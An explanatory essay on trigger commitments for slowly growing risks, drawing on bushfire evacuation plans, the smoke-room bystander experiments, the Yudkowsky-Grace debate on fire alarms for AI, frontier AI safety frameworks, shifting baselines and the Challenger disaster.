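# Trigger-based commitments for risks that grow gradually

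## What a trigger commitment is

A trigger commitment is an advance decision to take a stated action if a stated condition occurs. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of artificial intelligence, gave an example in 2021. Someone in a smoky room tells the others that the smoke is not much of a worry, but that they should go outside if the fire alarm goes off. If it does, the speaker's earlier statement gives them a reason to get up that has little to do with fear.

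The commitment addresses two problems. One is that people dislike looking afraid. The other is that people adjust to slow change.

Trigger commitments go by several names. Writers on AI policy call them if-then commitments. Humanitarian agencies call them anticipatory action, which OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, defines in PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action* as aid that starts once a forecast crosses a threshold agreed beforehand. Australian fire services tell people in fire-prone areas to choose a "trigger to leave". The fire services' version is the easiest to examine because it involves one family and a number that anyone can look up.

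### The parts, for one household

A complete trigger commitment has six parts. The *indicator* is a quantity or event that someone watches, the *response* is the promised action, and the *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which the response falls due. The other three parts are someone who decides whether the indicator has reached the threshold, someone who can change the rule, and a consequence for breaking the rule. A rule with no consequence at all is closer to an intention. Anticipation Hub's *What Is Anticipatory Action?* has a similar list for disaster aid, where the partners agree in advance on the actions, each partner's role, the threshold, and the amount and source of the money. The list includes money because humanitarian funding is often slow, and a response that waits for it may arrive after the flood.

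Suppose a couple with two children and a dog live in a timber house at the edge of a forest in Victoria, Australia. It is spring, and they want to decide when to leave ahead of a bushfire (wildfire).

Their indicator is the official fire danger rating for their district. The rating is based on a number called the Fire Behaviour Index, which depends on the forecast weather, the type of vegetation and the fuel on the ground. Tasmania Fire Service's *Fire Danger Rating System Explained* gives the nationwide bands, which include no rating below 12, Extreme from 50 to 99, and Catastrophic at 100 or more. The couple set their threshold at Extreme. Victoria's Country Fire Authority has a form for this decision, the *Bushfire Survival Plan*. A householder fills in the district and the date, and then, under the line "My Fire Danger Rating trigger to leave is", ticks Catastrophic or Extreme and either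 the night before or early in the morning.

The response is to drive to a grandmother's flat in town the night before, but the family needs to plan it in more detail. Queensland Fire Department's *Leave early* lists many questions for families to answer, such as which road they will take, what they will do if it is blocked, what happens to the pets, and who needs to know where they have gone. "Leave early" alone is too vague. *Protective Decision-Making in Bushfire Part 2* (Strahan and Gilbert, 2021), a review of 90 papers, found that residents of fire-prone areas are unsure what leaving early would mean for them. Experts also disagree about when it means leaving. Strahan and Gilbert count people as leaving early if they go as soon as they learn that a fire threatens their town. Jason Heffernan, the CFA's chief officer, uses the phrase for going before any fire has started, in Times News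 Group's *Leave early on extreme or catastrophic days* (2026). These departure times could be most of a day apart.

The authorities decide whether tomorrow counts as Extreme and publish the rating, so the couple only have to look it up. They could have picked an indicator that leaves more for them to work out. The International Association of Wildland Fire reports a suggestion that for some people the trigger might be a fire breaking out within, say, 5 kilometres of home. Under that rule the couple would have to find out where the fire is, and the Queensland Fire Department warns that power and internet connections often go down during a bushfire.

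The household version is weak because the couple can change the rule and will also be tempted to. The South Australian Country Fire Service's *Create your own Bushfire Plan, in 3 easy steps* recommends a written plan because it avoids arguments and delays, and warns that it is too late to choose once a fire threatens. But the plan will avoid few arguments if either parent can still change the "Extreme" trigger at nine in the evening. To prevent this, the couple might agree to revise the plan only in winter.

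Nobody will fine the family for breaking the rule, because Australian policy lets householders choose between leaving and staying to defend the house. Staying is dangerous, but it would be just as dangerous without the promise, so the only penalty the promise adds is social. Indigo Shire Council's *When will you leave?* advises that everyone in the household should know the trigger. The neighbours should know it too and, if possible, should hear when the family has gone. A family still at home on an Extreme morning then has to explain why it stayed. That penalty is modest, and it may not be enough to make them leave on a hot night with no fire anywhere.

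Few households identify a trigger for leaving. Strahan and Gilbert cite research on people who intended to leave, in which 35% had a plan. Only 7% of those with a plan had identified a trigger, or about one in forty of all those who intended to leave.

### What it differs from

The usual alternative is to judge each case as it comes. Strahan and Gilbert report CFA surveys of 3,542 people between 2018 and 2021, in which an average of 45.4% said they would delay their decision. Only 8.1% would leave before any fire started on a day of high fire danger. The paper *‘Wait and See’* reports that 30% of residents surveyed in at-risk communities in south-eastern Australia intended, on a day of Extreme danger, to see how a fire developed before committing to anything. Some thought that waiting carried little risk, or that others would warn or protect them if things got serious. Some believed they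 could defend the house against a smaller fire, and some were reluctant to face the costs and dangers of leaving for nothing. Concern about appearances may also play a part, as Strahan and Gilbert cite research that links leaving early to shame and embarrassment, particularly for men, and to seeming cowardly.

The practical reasons for waiting have some merit, because somebody who waits can use what they learn in the meantime. The couple with the Extreme rule have agreed to ignore some of that information, such as the wind dropping at dusk. But Strahan and Gilbert associate delay with poor decisions and dangerous late evacuation, and they note that householders who delay also prepare less than those who have decided in advance whether to stay or to go.

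An unconditional promise to spend the whole summer in town would protect the family better, but it would be very hard to keep. In some parts of Tasmania, according to the Tasmania Fire Service, Extreme and Catastrophic ratings occur about ten times a year. The conditional promise there means about ten nights away from home, compared with about ninety for the whole summer. The condition also makes it easier for people to agree. If one parent expects a terrible fire season and the other thinks the talk is overblown, both can sign the plan, because the sceptic expects to spend almost no nights away.

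The couple can believe the rating, and even believe that a fire is likely, and still stay at home without contradicting themselves, because a forecast doesn't commit them to any action. Their trigger commitment combines the forecast with a decision about how to respond to it.

An alarm that nobody is obliged to act on is harder to tell apart from a trigger, because the same device can be both. AFAC's *AFDRS Key Messages*, from the national council of Australian fire and emergency services, includes the slogan "The rating is your trigger to act." But the rating comes with advice, and it becomes a trigger when a household adopts it as one. The same is true of AFAC's separate official warnings, which concern an emergency that is already happening, while a rating concerns how dangerous a fire could be if one started. A family can receive either without knowing what the family will do next. In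 Grace's smoky room, the existing alarm became a trigger when one person told the others what would follow if it rang.

### Errors, lead time and common knowledge

A trigger can fail in two ways. In a *false alarm*, the trigger fires but the danger doesn't come, as when the family spends the night on a sofa bed and there is no fire. In a *miss*, the danger comes but the trigger doesn't fire, as when a fire destroys the house on a day when the index is at 45, just below Extreme. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table*, a short guide to flood alarms, lists these errors alongside the two good outcomes, a hit (a warning and then a flood) and a correct negative (no warning and no flood).

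Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), an instruction for American forecasters, says that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, can be justified when a miss would have serious consequences, even if many false alarms result. But false alarms can also do harm. Strahan and Gilbert describe residents who ignored warnings because earlier ones had proved false, during the Black Saturday fires that killed 173 people in Victoria in 2009. Australian research has found that people were less likely to evacuate after false alarms, but North American research has not.

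*Lead time* is the time between reaching the threshold and reaching the danger. AFAC says ratings come out up to four days ahead, so the couple may have days to pack. If their threshold were instead a fire 5 kilometres away, they might have less than an hour.

*Common knowledge* is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all know that their instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows until one of them says it aloud. If the couple announce their trigger at a street meeting, their plan becomes common knowledge too, because each neighbour knows it and knows that the others know it.

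### Frontier AI developers

The idea matters to AI policy because several AI companies have written rules of this form for themselves. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the term as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy. Nine set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability (real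 help in making a biological weapon, for instance) that call for stronger safeguards, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the approach, argued in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that companies and regulators can adopt such rules without first agreeing on whether the danger is imminent, much as the two parents could. The question of who may change the rule also arises here. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. The California law requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks, but they may alter them if they publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. Some proposals would set limits shared by several developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer,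 Jared Kaplan, welcomed one such proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each developer would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

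## How an early commitment can make caution less embarrassing

The couple in Victoria chose their trigger in spring, with no fire in sight. Choosing early may help partly by making caution less embarrassing. Someone who packs the car on a hot, still evening looks organised rather than nervous if they are doing it because the rating reached a level the family agreed on months ago. This explanation rests on a hypothesis that Grace (2021) calls *fear shame*, that people act less cautiously in public because they expect others to judge them for seeming afraid.

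An early promise can relieve the social pressure against caution only if that pressure exists. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how the presence of other people affects the way someone responds to an emergency. In the best-known experiment, a room filled with smoke.

### The smoke experiment

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described an experiment in which they piped white smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% went to tell somebody about the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who had instructions to look unconcerned, the figure fell to 10%. The researchers also tested eight groups of three students with no actors, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of the groups (38%).

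If company made no difference, each student would fail to report with a probability of 0.25, and all three would fail with a probability of 0.25 cubed, or about 0.016. Somebody should then have reported the smoke in over 98% of the groups. The observed rate of 38% would be expected if each student had only about a 15% chance of reporting. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. The smoke was also hard to ignore by the end. Of the 24 students in these groups, only one reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

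The groups without actors are more informative. Someone sitting with two calm actors has a fair reason to think the smoke is harmless, since two other people can see it and seem untroubled. In a group of three ordinary students, nobody knows more than the others. Each sees the other two looking calm and treats that as evidence that the smoke is harmless, although they may look calm for the same reason. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

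It is less clear that the students were hiding fear. Those who stayed put told the researchers they had decided there was no fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two, from different groups, suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others. Latané and Darley favoured the view that calm companions change how a person interprets the smoke. Grace thinks the interviews are weak evidence against fear shame, because somebody who would hate to look scared might well settle on an innocent explanation and believe it. But fear shame doesn't explain all of the delay in groups, because some of it came before anyone had noticed the smoke. Students on their own typically noticed it in under five seconds, while the first person to notice it in a group typically took 20. Latané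 and Darley attribute this difference to people in company keeping their eyes on their work to avoid staring.

A British team later reran the experiment for a film. Dominic Abrams, the professor who appears in it, told Grace that the participants were real and that people were always slower when they had company, but the team never wrote it up. The published follow-up is mostly about situations where somebody else needs help. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, Latané and Darley thought people in company are slower to help because each person assumes that others will step in, and because they are uncertain or see that those nearby are doing nothing. Latané and Steve Nida reviewed the research in 1981. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) updated the review with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, and again found that people are less likely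 to help when others are present.

That result concerns each individual bystander, and it doesn't follow that a victim is worse off with more people around. Stalder reanalyzed the 1981 data, correcting a small miscalculation, and found that when bystanders could barely communicate, victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one person. When bystanders could communicate fully, group size made no difference. In the smoke experiment, however, whole groups did worse than single students. When three people could see each other's faces, someone reported the smoke in 38% of groups, while 75% of students who were alone reported it.

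### Whether the effect shrinks in real danger

Nobody in the smoke experiment was in danger, so people might respond better when someone is. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a 2005 experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants went to help if they were alone, but only 6% did if another apparent participant sat with them. When he was large and brutish, 44% went to help if they were alone and 40% if they had company, so company made little difference.

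In their meta-analysis, Fischer and colleagues link this kind of result to recognition. People recognize a dangerous emergency as real faster and more clearly, which rouses them to act. The paper also supports a second explanation, since the bystander effect is weaker when bystanders can offer physical support. Another person in the room is a possible ally against a large and violent man, but that does little for someone wondering whether to mention a smell of smoke.

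Individual bystanders can be quite reluctant to step into a fight even when someone in the crowd usually does. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied CCTV footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened about nine times out of ten, according to PsyBlog, and the article *Bystander Effect* adds that someone was more likely to help when more bystanders were present. If each person in a crowd of ten independently had only a 20% chance of stepping in, at least one would still do so about 89% of the time.

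The effect can also persist when someone else is in grave danger. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, a 2024 study, found that people were less willing to run for help or fetch a defibrillator when others were present or when they could see someone more competent nearby. In a Spanish study of reactions to partner violence, *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, people who imagined being one of several witnesses felt slightly less responsible than those who imagined being the only one, but they were about as willing to call the police. Both studies measured what people said they would do, and the students in the smoke-filled room would probably also have said they would report the smoke.

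On balance, the effect seems to shrink when the danger is unmistakable, and less reliably when the danger is serious but not obvious. This is a problem for risks that grow slowly, because the signs stay ambiguous for most of their course. By the time the signs are clear enough to overcome people's reluctance, much of the time to act may have passed.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, used the smoke experiment in a 2017 essay to explain what a fire alarm is for. He thought alarms were bad at their apparent purpose, informing people of a fire. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire, and he considered smoke from under a door stronger evidence. Yet people are quicker to leave for an alarm than for smoke.

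He attributed this to common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it, so everyone knows they can walk out without losing face. Smoke doesn't create this common knowledge, because each person can wonder whether the others have noticed it and what they make of it. On this account, people who hesitate believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really unsure how they will look if they leave.

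Yudkowsky then argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will have no fire alarm, because people could always dispute the signs that it was coming. When a computer masters a task that once seemed to require real intelligence, critics can say the task was easier than anyone had thought. Experts close to a breakthrough have also failed to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thought that people who wait until it is respectable to worry about AI will still be waiting when artificial general intelligence arrives.

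He offered a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They imagine that they believe such an AI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, that everyone else believes this too, and that everyone agrees on what people should do at that point. If acting now feels much easier, the arrival date was not the real source of their hesitation.

Yudkowsky did not think naming a sign in advance would solve the problem, because he expected that anyone who proposed one would soon meet somebody proposing a completely different one. This is a serious difficulty for an alarm meant to prompt the whole world to act. A trigger commitment needs much less agreement, because only the people making the promise have to accept the sign.

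### Grace's reply

Grace tentatively accepts that people fear looking afraid, but she disputes that alarms remove this fear. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rings, and the people sitting with calm actors stay where they are. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for somebody to tell them what to do. She also discusses a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Ed Galea, an evacuation expert, has said that diners who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarms but felt they had time to finish eating. Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is.

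She also objects on logical grounds that common knowledge is easily lost. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be certain that everyone present considers leaving acceptable, and with that doubt the knowledge is no longer common. The contrast with smoke is also weaker than it looks, because others in the room who have seen the smoke will understand why a person is leaving, and those who haven't will have no reason to think that person is frightened.

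In place of one mechanism Grace proposes several, each of which works partly and in some places:

- An alarm is *impersonal evidence*. Somebody who gets up because of a smell stakes their own judgement on it, while somebody who gets up because of a detector can point at the detector.
- It can supply *another motive*. If a frail mother insists on going outside at the first sign of smoke, her child can take her out without seeming scared.
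- *Authority* matters in schools and student halls, where anyone who stays inside will have an argument with the staff.
- *Norms* work in a similar way, since leaving may simply be what a cooperative person does.
- An *earlier commitment* can help too, as it does for Grace's speaker in the smoky room.
- The *noise* is horrible, and even people who don't believe in the fire would like to get away from it.

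Grace suspects that fire alarms mainly alert people who are asleep or in another part of the building and so haven't noticed the fire.

On Grace's account, caution can become socially acceptable gradually, so people can act on a risk without the single, universally recognised alarm that Yudkowsky thinks they need. One colleague who worries aloud makes it easier for the next to do so, and a survey of experts gives people something to cite. Grace points out that governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and that biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, both without such an alarm. These cases show that groups can act on ambiguous evidence, but not that they usually do so in time. Grace admits that the usual process of slowly escalating concern "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

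Grace's remarks on authority contain the idea that matters most for trigger commitments. Suppose a student leaves a hall of residence because the university police insist, and the police insist because their protocol requires it. Somebody must have chosen caution without being forced to. Grace explains that this person wasn't embarrassed because they were "writing a cautious policy for someone else, from a distance", long before any emergency. A dean who signs an evacuation rule in advance doesn't seem afraid of a fire, and doesn't have to seem afraid when the alarm goes off, because the rule already requires people to leave. Grace concludes that where people have reasons to underreact, somebody should write the policy early, or the task should go to people who have nothing to fear.

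A trigger commitment works the same way, except that the person who makes the rule is also the one who later follows it. They may make it months earlier, in a quiet office.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose half the members of a group are timid and half are steady. An observer who knows nothing else about a member puts the chance that she is timid at 50%. Then moderate smoke enters the room. Only timid people would choose to leave at this level, so if she walks out, the observer's estimate rises to 100%.

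Now suppose that earlier, before there was any smoke, each member had a chance to promise to leave if the alarm rang. Of the timid, 90% promised, and so did 60% of the steady. The alarm rings at the same moderate level of smoke, and everyone who promised leaves. In a group of 100 people, that means 45 timid people and 30 steady ones. The observer can now calculate the chance that any one of them is timid:

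45 ÷ (45 + 30) = 60%

Leaving is now much weaker evidence of timidity, because many steady people are leaving too. If the observer heard the promises, leaving on the day does no further harm to the member's reputation, because the observer's estimate that she is timid already rose from 50% to 60% when she promised and doesn't change when she keeps her word.

This can change what she does. Suppose getting out of the smoke is worth 3 units to her, and she loses 1 unit for every ten percentage points the observer's estimate rises. Without a promise, she would lose 5 units by leaving, so she stays and breathes the smoke. She leaves if she has promised to, because she loses only 1 unit by promising and then leaving.

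The cover that the agreement gives timid people depends on the steady members keeping their promises. If half of the 30 steady members stay in their seats, 45 timid and 15 steady people walk out, and the estimated chance that any one of them is timid rises to 75%. If all 30 stay, it goes back to 100%. A timid person who relies on such an agreement therefore needs some assurance that braver people will honour it even when they see no need to leave.

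### When the promise itself looks fearful

Observers can also draw conclusions from whether someone promises to leave. In the illustration, 5 timid people and 20 steady ones declined to promise, so an observer would put the chance that a refuser is timid at only 20%. This gives anyone who wants to look steady a reason to refuse. If that reasoning left only 10% of the steady members promising, an observer would put the chance that a promiser is timid at 90%, and the promise would gain a member very little over simply walking out.

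How bad this is depends on when someone proposes the rule. If the room is already filling with smoke, timid people will accept the rule and steady people will scoff. If the danger is remote, a steady person loses almost nothing by agreeing, just as the sceptical parent could sign the bushfire plan while expecting a mild summer. Grace's speaker in the smoky room makes a late promise somewhat less embarrassing by first saying that the smoke isn't much of a worry. But this disclaimer will help only if people who really aren't worried use it too.

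A rule that covers everyone avoids the problem. If both timid and steady people must leave, an observer who sees someone leave has no reason to change the estimated chance that the person is timid, which stays at 50%. A building's evacuation rule works roughly this way. A voluntary promise by one member is the weakest form of commitment. Organisations face a similar difficulty, and staff at Anthropic have discussed how pausing alone would look.

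### Grace's doubt about commitment

Grace doubts that earlier commitment explains much of how real fire alarms work, and she is probably right. Few office workers have promised to leave when the alarm rings. Those who leave do so because of the staff, the noise or the example of others.

This limits what we can conclude from fire alarms, but it doesn't show that commitments fail where people do make them. A well-made trigger commitment can include several of the other mechanisms. The official fire danger rating gives the family in Victoria impersonal evidence, and telling the neighbours gives the family a motive besides fear. If an organisation adopts the rule, its staff can point to an authority.

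Grace also suggests setting a personal trigger, though for a different reason. People who state in advance what would make them act can more easily notice if their standards later slip, which may happen as a worsening situation comes to feel normal. She also recommends building alarms deliberately, by choosing measurable benchmarks before the social pressure arrives and getting respected authorities to agree on what should happen when each one is reached. A related suggestion is to have fire wardens. The people in the film who sat through the alarm moved quickly once a person in a vest told them to, and she imagines an employee at an AI company with the authority to pause a project.

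The idea still lacks direct evidence. In the smoke experiments, nobody asked the students beforehand what they would do if an alarm rang. Repeating the experiments with that question, and having half of the groups make the promise aloud, would be an inexpensive test.

### Embarrassment about more than fear

By the end of her essay, Grace doubts her own term. She lists actions that feel hard in the same way as leaving a smoky room but don't involve fear, such as wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation, or getting up to dance when nobody else is dancing. She imagines hundred-dollar bills falling past the window while a group fills in questionnaires, and suspects that getting up would be awkward then too, perhaps because people dislike standing out.

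Experiments on bystanders give this some support. Chekroun and Brauer (2002) had actors write graffiti in a shopping centre lift or throw a plastic bottle into the bushes of a neighbourhood park. People disapproved of both equally. Bystanders were less likely to object to the graffiti when others were present, but this was not true of the littering, which they felt affected them more personally. Onlookers who stay quiet about graffiti are probably not worried about seeming afraid of it. In *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior*, an experimenter in a bar knocked over a canister of breathalyser mouthpieces, sometimes near two actors who looked up and then carried on writing. People who had been drinking helped faster in the presence of others. Alcohol tends to make people less self-conscious, so the result is consistent with a general inhibition, though picking up mouthpieces is very different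 from fleeing a fire.

Grace suggests that walking out may also feel like a bid for leadership. The person who stands up is implicitly asking the others to follow, and it hurts if nobody does. To separate this from fear shame, she proposes imagining that someone leaves with the words "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person". Saying this should make leaving harder if people mainly dread looking afraid, but easier if they mainly dread a failed bid, since the speaker isn't asking anyone to follow. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

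Under the wider explanation, a commitment is more useful when the whole group shares it. If everyone has agreed to go outside when the alarm sounds, the first person to stand up is only following the plan, and others will soon join them. Someone who has privately decided to leave will stand out as much as if they had made no commitment.

Some inaction may involve no embarrassment. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. Students who believed that four others could also hear it were slower to help than those who thought they were the only listener, although the others couldn't see what they did. Darley and Latané concluded that students felt less personally responsible when they thought others could hear. Grace dislikes needing two theories for such similar results, but both effects may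 have occurred in the smoke experiment, since one report of smoke is enough and each student could leave it to the others.

A market game shows how this can happen even without shame. The Psychologist describes an online study in which over 2,000 people imagined renting market stalls in groups of two or five and earning a dollar a day. The manager sometimes needed help from one of them. Whoever helped lost 50 cents, and if nobody helped, everyone lost the full dollar. Suppose that all the players know about the request, know that the others know, and care only about money. In the symmetrical solution, where every player is equally likely to help, each is indifferent between helping and waiting. This requires a one-half chance that none of the others helps. With two players, each helps half the time, and the manager gets help 75% of the time. With five, each helps only about 16% of the time,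 and the manager gets help about 58% of the time.

Common knowledge that somebody should act can leave everybody waiting for somebody else. In many responses to danger, such as reporting smoke or halting a shared project, one person can act for everyone, as in the market game. Leaving a burning building is different because nobody can leave on another person's behalf. When one person's action is enough, a trigger commitment can reduce the waiting by naming who must act.

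### When the calm group is right

The students who stayed in the smoky room were correct, since there was no fire. Grace takes this more seriously than most accounts of the experiment do. A group can notice more and knows more than one person, so if three people each find the evidence doubtful, doing nothing may be sensible. Perhaps people overreact when they are alone. Embarrassment might even be useful if it stops people from evacuating a building over minor smoke, such as from burnt toast. In Grace's informal Twitter poll, a decent fraction of people said they felt social pressure to be cautious more often than pressure to be bold.

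However, the smoke experiment is poor evidence that groups know best. Three people have better information than one only if they share it, and these students mostly sat in silence and watched each other's faces. They also could not have known that the smoke was harmless, and a policy of ignoring unexplained smoke would be very dangerous in the occasional real fire.

The objection still has some force against trigger commitments, because a promise to leave when the alarm sounds removes a restraint on needless alarm as well as on justified caution. But the promise moves the argument to an earlier date. The steady members can still object that the detector is too sensitive while the group is discussing the rule, when nobody has to look brave. If they lose that argument and the detector really is too sensitive, the whole group will go outside whenever someone makes toast, so the value of making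 caution less embarrassing depends on how well the threshold is set.

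## Why gradual change escapes case-by-case judgement

People can fail to act on a slowly growing danger even when nobody minds looking afraid. If they judge each day separately, they compare it with the days just before, find little difference and carry on. The *boiling-frog problem* is this failure to respond to a danger that grows in steps each too small to prompt action. The name comes from the story of a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in slowly heated water until it dies.

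Real frogs mostly try to escape as they are heated. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a healthy frog tried to escape once the water reached 25 °C, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed where it was. A few years later Carl Fratscher heated the water far more slowly, by about 0.002 °C a second, and in two of his experiments the frog stayed until it stopped breathing. Modern biologists reject the story that a frog will stay in slowly heated water until it dies. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, said that a frog grows more active as the water warms and eventually jumps out if it can. In 2018 researchers in São Paulo warmed bullfrogs in a dry container, though never as slowly as Fratscher. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the rate of heating made no difference. These frogs behaved as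 if they had a fixed threshold, which people facing slow change often lack.

The frog is therefore only a metaphor, but it is still common in writing about climate change and has spread to writing about AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), uses it to describe AI risks that build up slowly and weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

### Moving baselines

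In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from that point. Stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation began work, so the newcomers measured from a lower level. This is an example of a *moving baseline*, a sense of what is normal that shifts with recent experience.

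*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages see the state of nature. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 (86%) of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction. For fish and other shrinking resources, the figure was 22 out of 23. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers listed over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted by fishing than the oldest did.

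The review has some weaknesses. Its count doesn't account for the size of each difference or whether chance could explain it. About 80% of the measures came from groups such as fishers and farmers. Soga and Gaston suspect that some fisheries studies went unpublished because they found no effect of age. The same pattern would appear if older people remembered the past too fondly.

Baselines can shift much faster than one generation replaces another. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) counted how many of 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States mentioned the weather, by county and week. People commented more when the temperature was unusual for the place and season. But unusual cold stopped attracting extra comment once a county had experienced it for more than five years in a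 row, and unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster. The results were consistent with people comparing temperatures with those of two to eight years earlier, giving most weight to years two to four.

Moore and colleagues tested whether people stop remarking on cold weather because they have adapted to it, for example by buying better coats. They measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Mood was still worse during unusual cold or humid heat after five to ten years of it, so people seem to have stopped being surprised by the weather without minding it any less.

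The team then applied its moving baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. The United States becomes much hotter by 2100 compared with the average for 1981 to 2010. But compared with the moving baseline, a typical year is only slightly warmer than people expect, and about a quarter of years are cooler. Twitter posts measure conversation, though, and are weak evidence of what people believe or which policies they support. Moore and colleagues also think people may find it harder to get used to storms, fires and floods than to average temperatures.

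Analysts have to choose a baseline too. *Decoding climate anomalies* compares the heatwave of August 2003 with two reference periods. The heatwave looks extreme against a 30-year average, but most decision-makers would probably not consider it extreme compared with the years 2018 to 2022, which were hot and dry.

### A model of the gap

A simple model makes clear how a moving baseline can prevent people from ever reacting. At each step, people compare the current level of a danger with their baseline. They react if the gap is larger than *d*. If they don't react, their baseline moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the level they have just seen. Meanwhile the danger grows by *g* at every step. Each new gap is therefore whatever remains of the old one, plus the new growth:

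new gap = (1 − *a*) × old gap + *g*

The gap stops changing when it reaches *g*/*a*, because the baseline then catches up by as much as the danger grows. Suppose *g* is 1, *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 3, and both the danger and the baseline start at zero.

| Step | Danger | Baseline | Gap | Do people react? | Has a fixed threshold of 10 fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No | No |
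| 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 | No | No |
| 10 | 10 | about 8 | about 2 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 100 | about 98 | about 2 | No | Yes, 90 steps ago |

The gap settles at 2, so nobody ever reacts, however large the danger becomes.

The gap also equals the growth per step multiplied by the average age of the experience in the baseline, here two steps. This lets us apply the model roughly to the weather. If people's sense of normal comes from weather that is on average four years old, and the local temperature rises by 0.05 °C a year, then this year seems 0.2 °C too warm. Fifty years later the temperature has risen by 2.5 °C, but the year still seems only 0.2 °C too warm.

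People in this model respond to the speed of a change and ignore its level. They would react to a harmless jump of 4 but not to a steady climb to 100. They do eventually notice a danger that accelerates, but possibly late. If the danger starts at 1 and grows by 10% a step, people react at step 31, when it has passed 19. A threshold of 10 would have triggered a response at step 25. If people instead judge the danger by its percentage above their baseline, they may never react, because that percentage stays at about 20%.

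The model gives no reason to think that 10 is the right threshold. It also assumes that the threshold stays at 10, but in practice organisations can get used to a breach and change the threshold.

### Accepting small breaches

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The designers had expected the gas never to touch the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that it had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, responded to the growing evidence of damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. In 1982 NASA managers accepted that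 the second ring in each joint could not be relied on as a backup and changed the joint's official safety classification, but NASA continued to fly the shuttle.

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls that she found in the documents people who consistently followed their own procedures. She had expected to find that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She called what had happened the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to treat departures from its standards as normal.

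In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage seemed less alarming at the time than in hindsight. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. When something unprecedented happened, they thought it was unlikely to happen again. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as they expected. Each review started from what the previous one had accepted, and in the model's terms, the baseline moved all the way to each new observation.

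NASA did stop flights for problems that were clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it kept flying with ambiguous ones. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, to a piece of insulating foam. Foam had been coming loose for years, and Vaughan, who worked on the investigation, found that NASA had come to accept it in much the same way.

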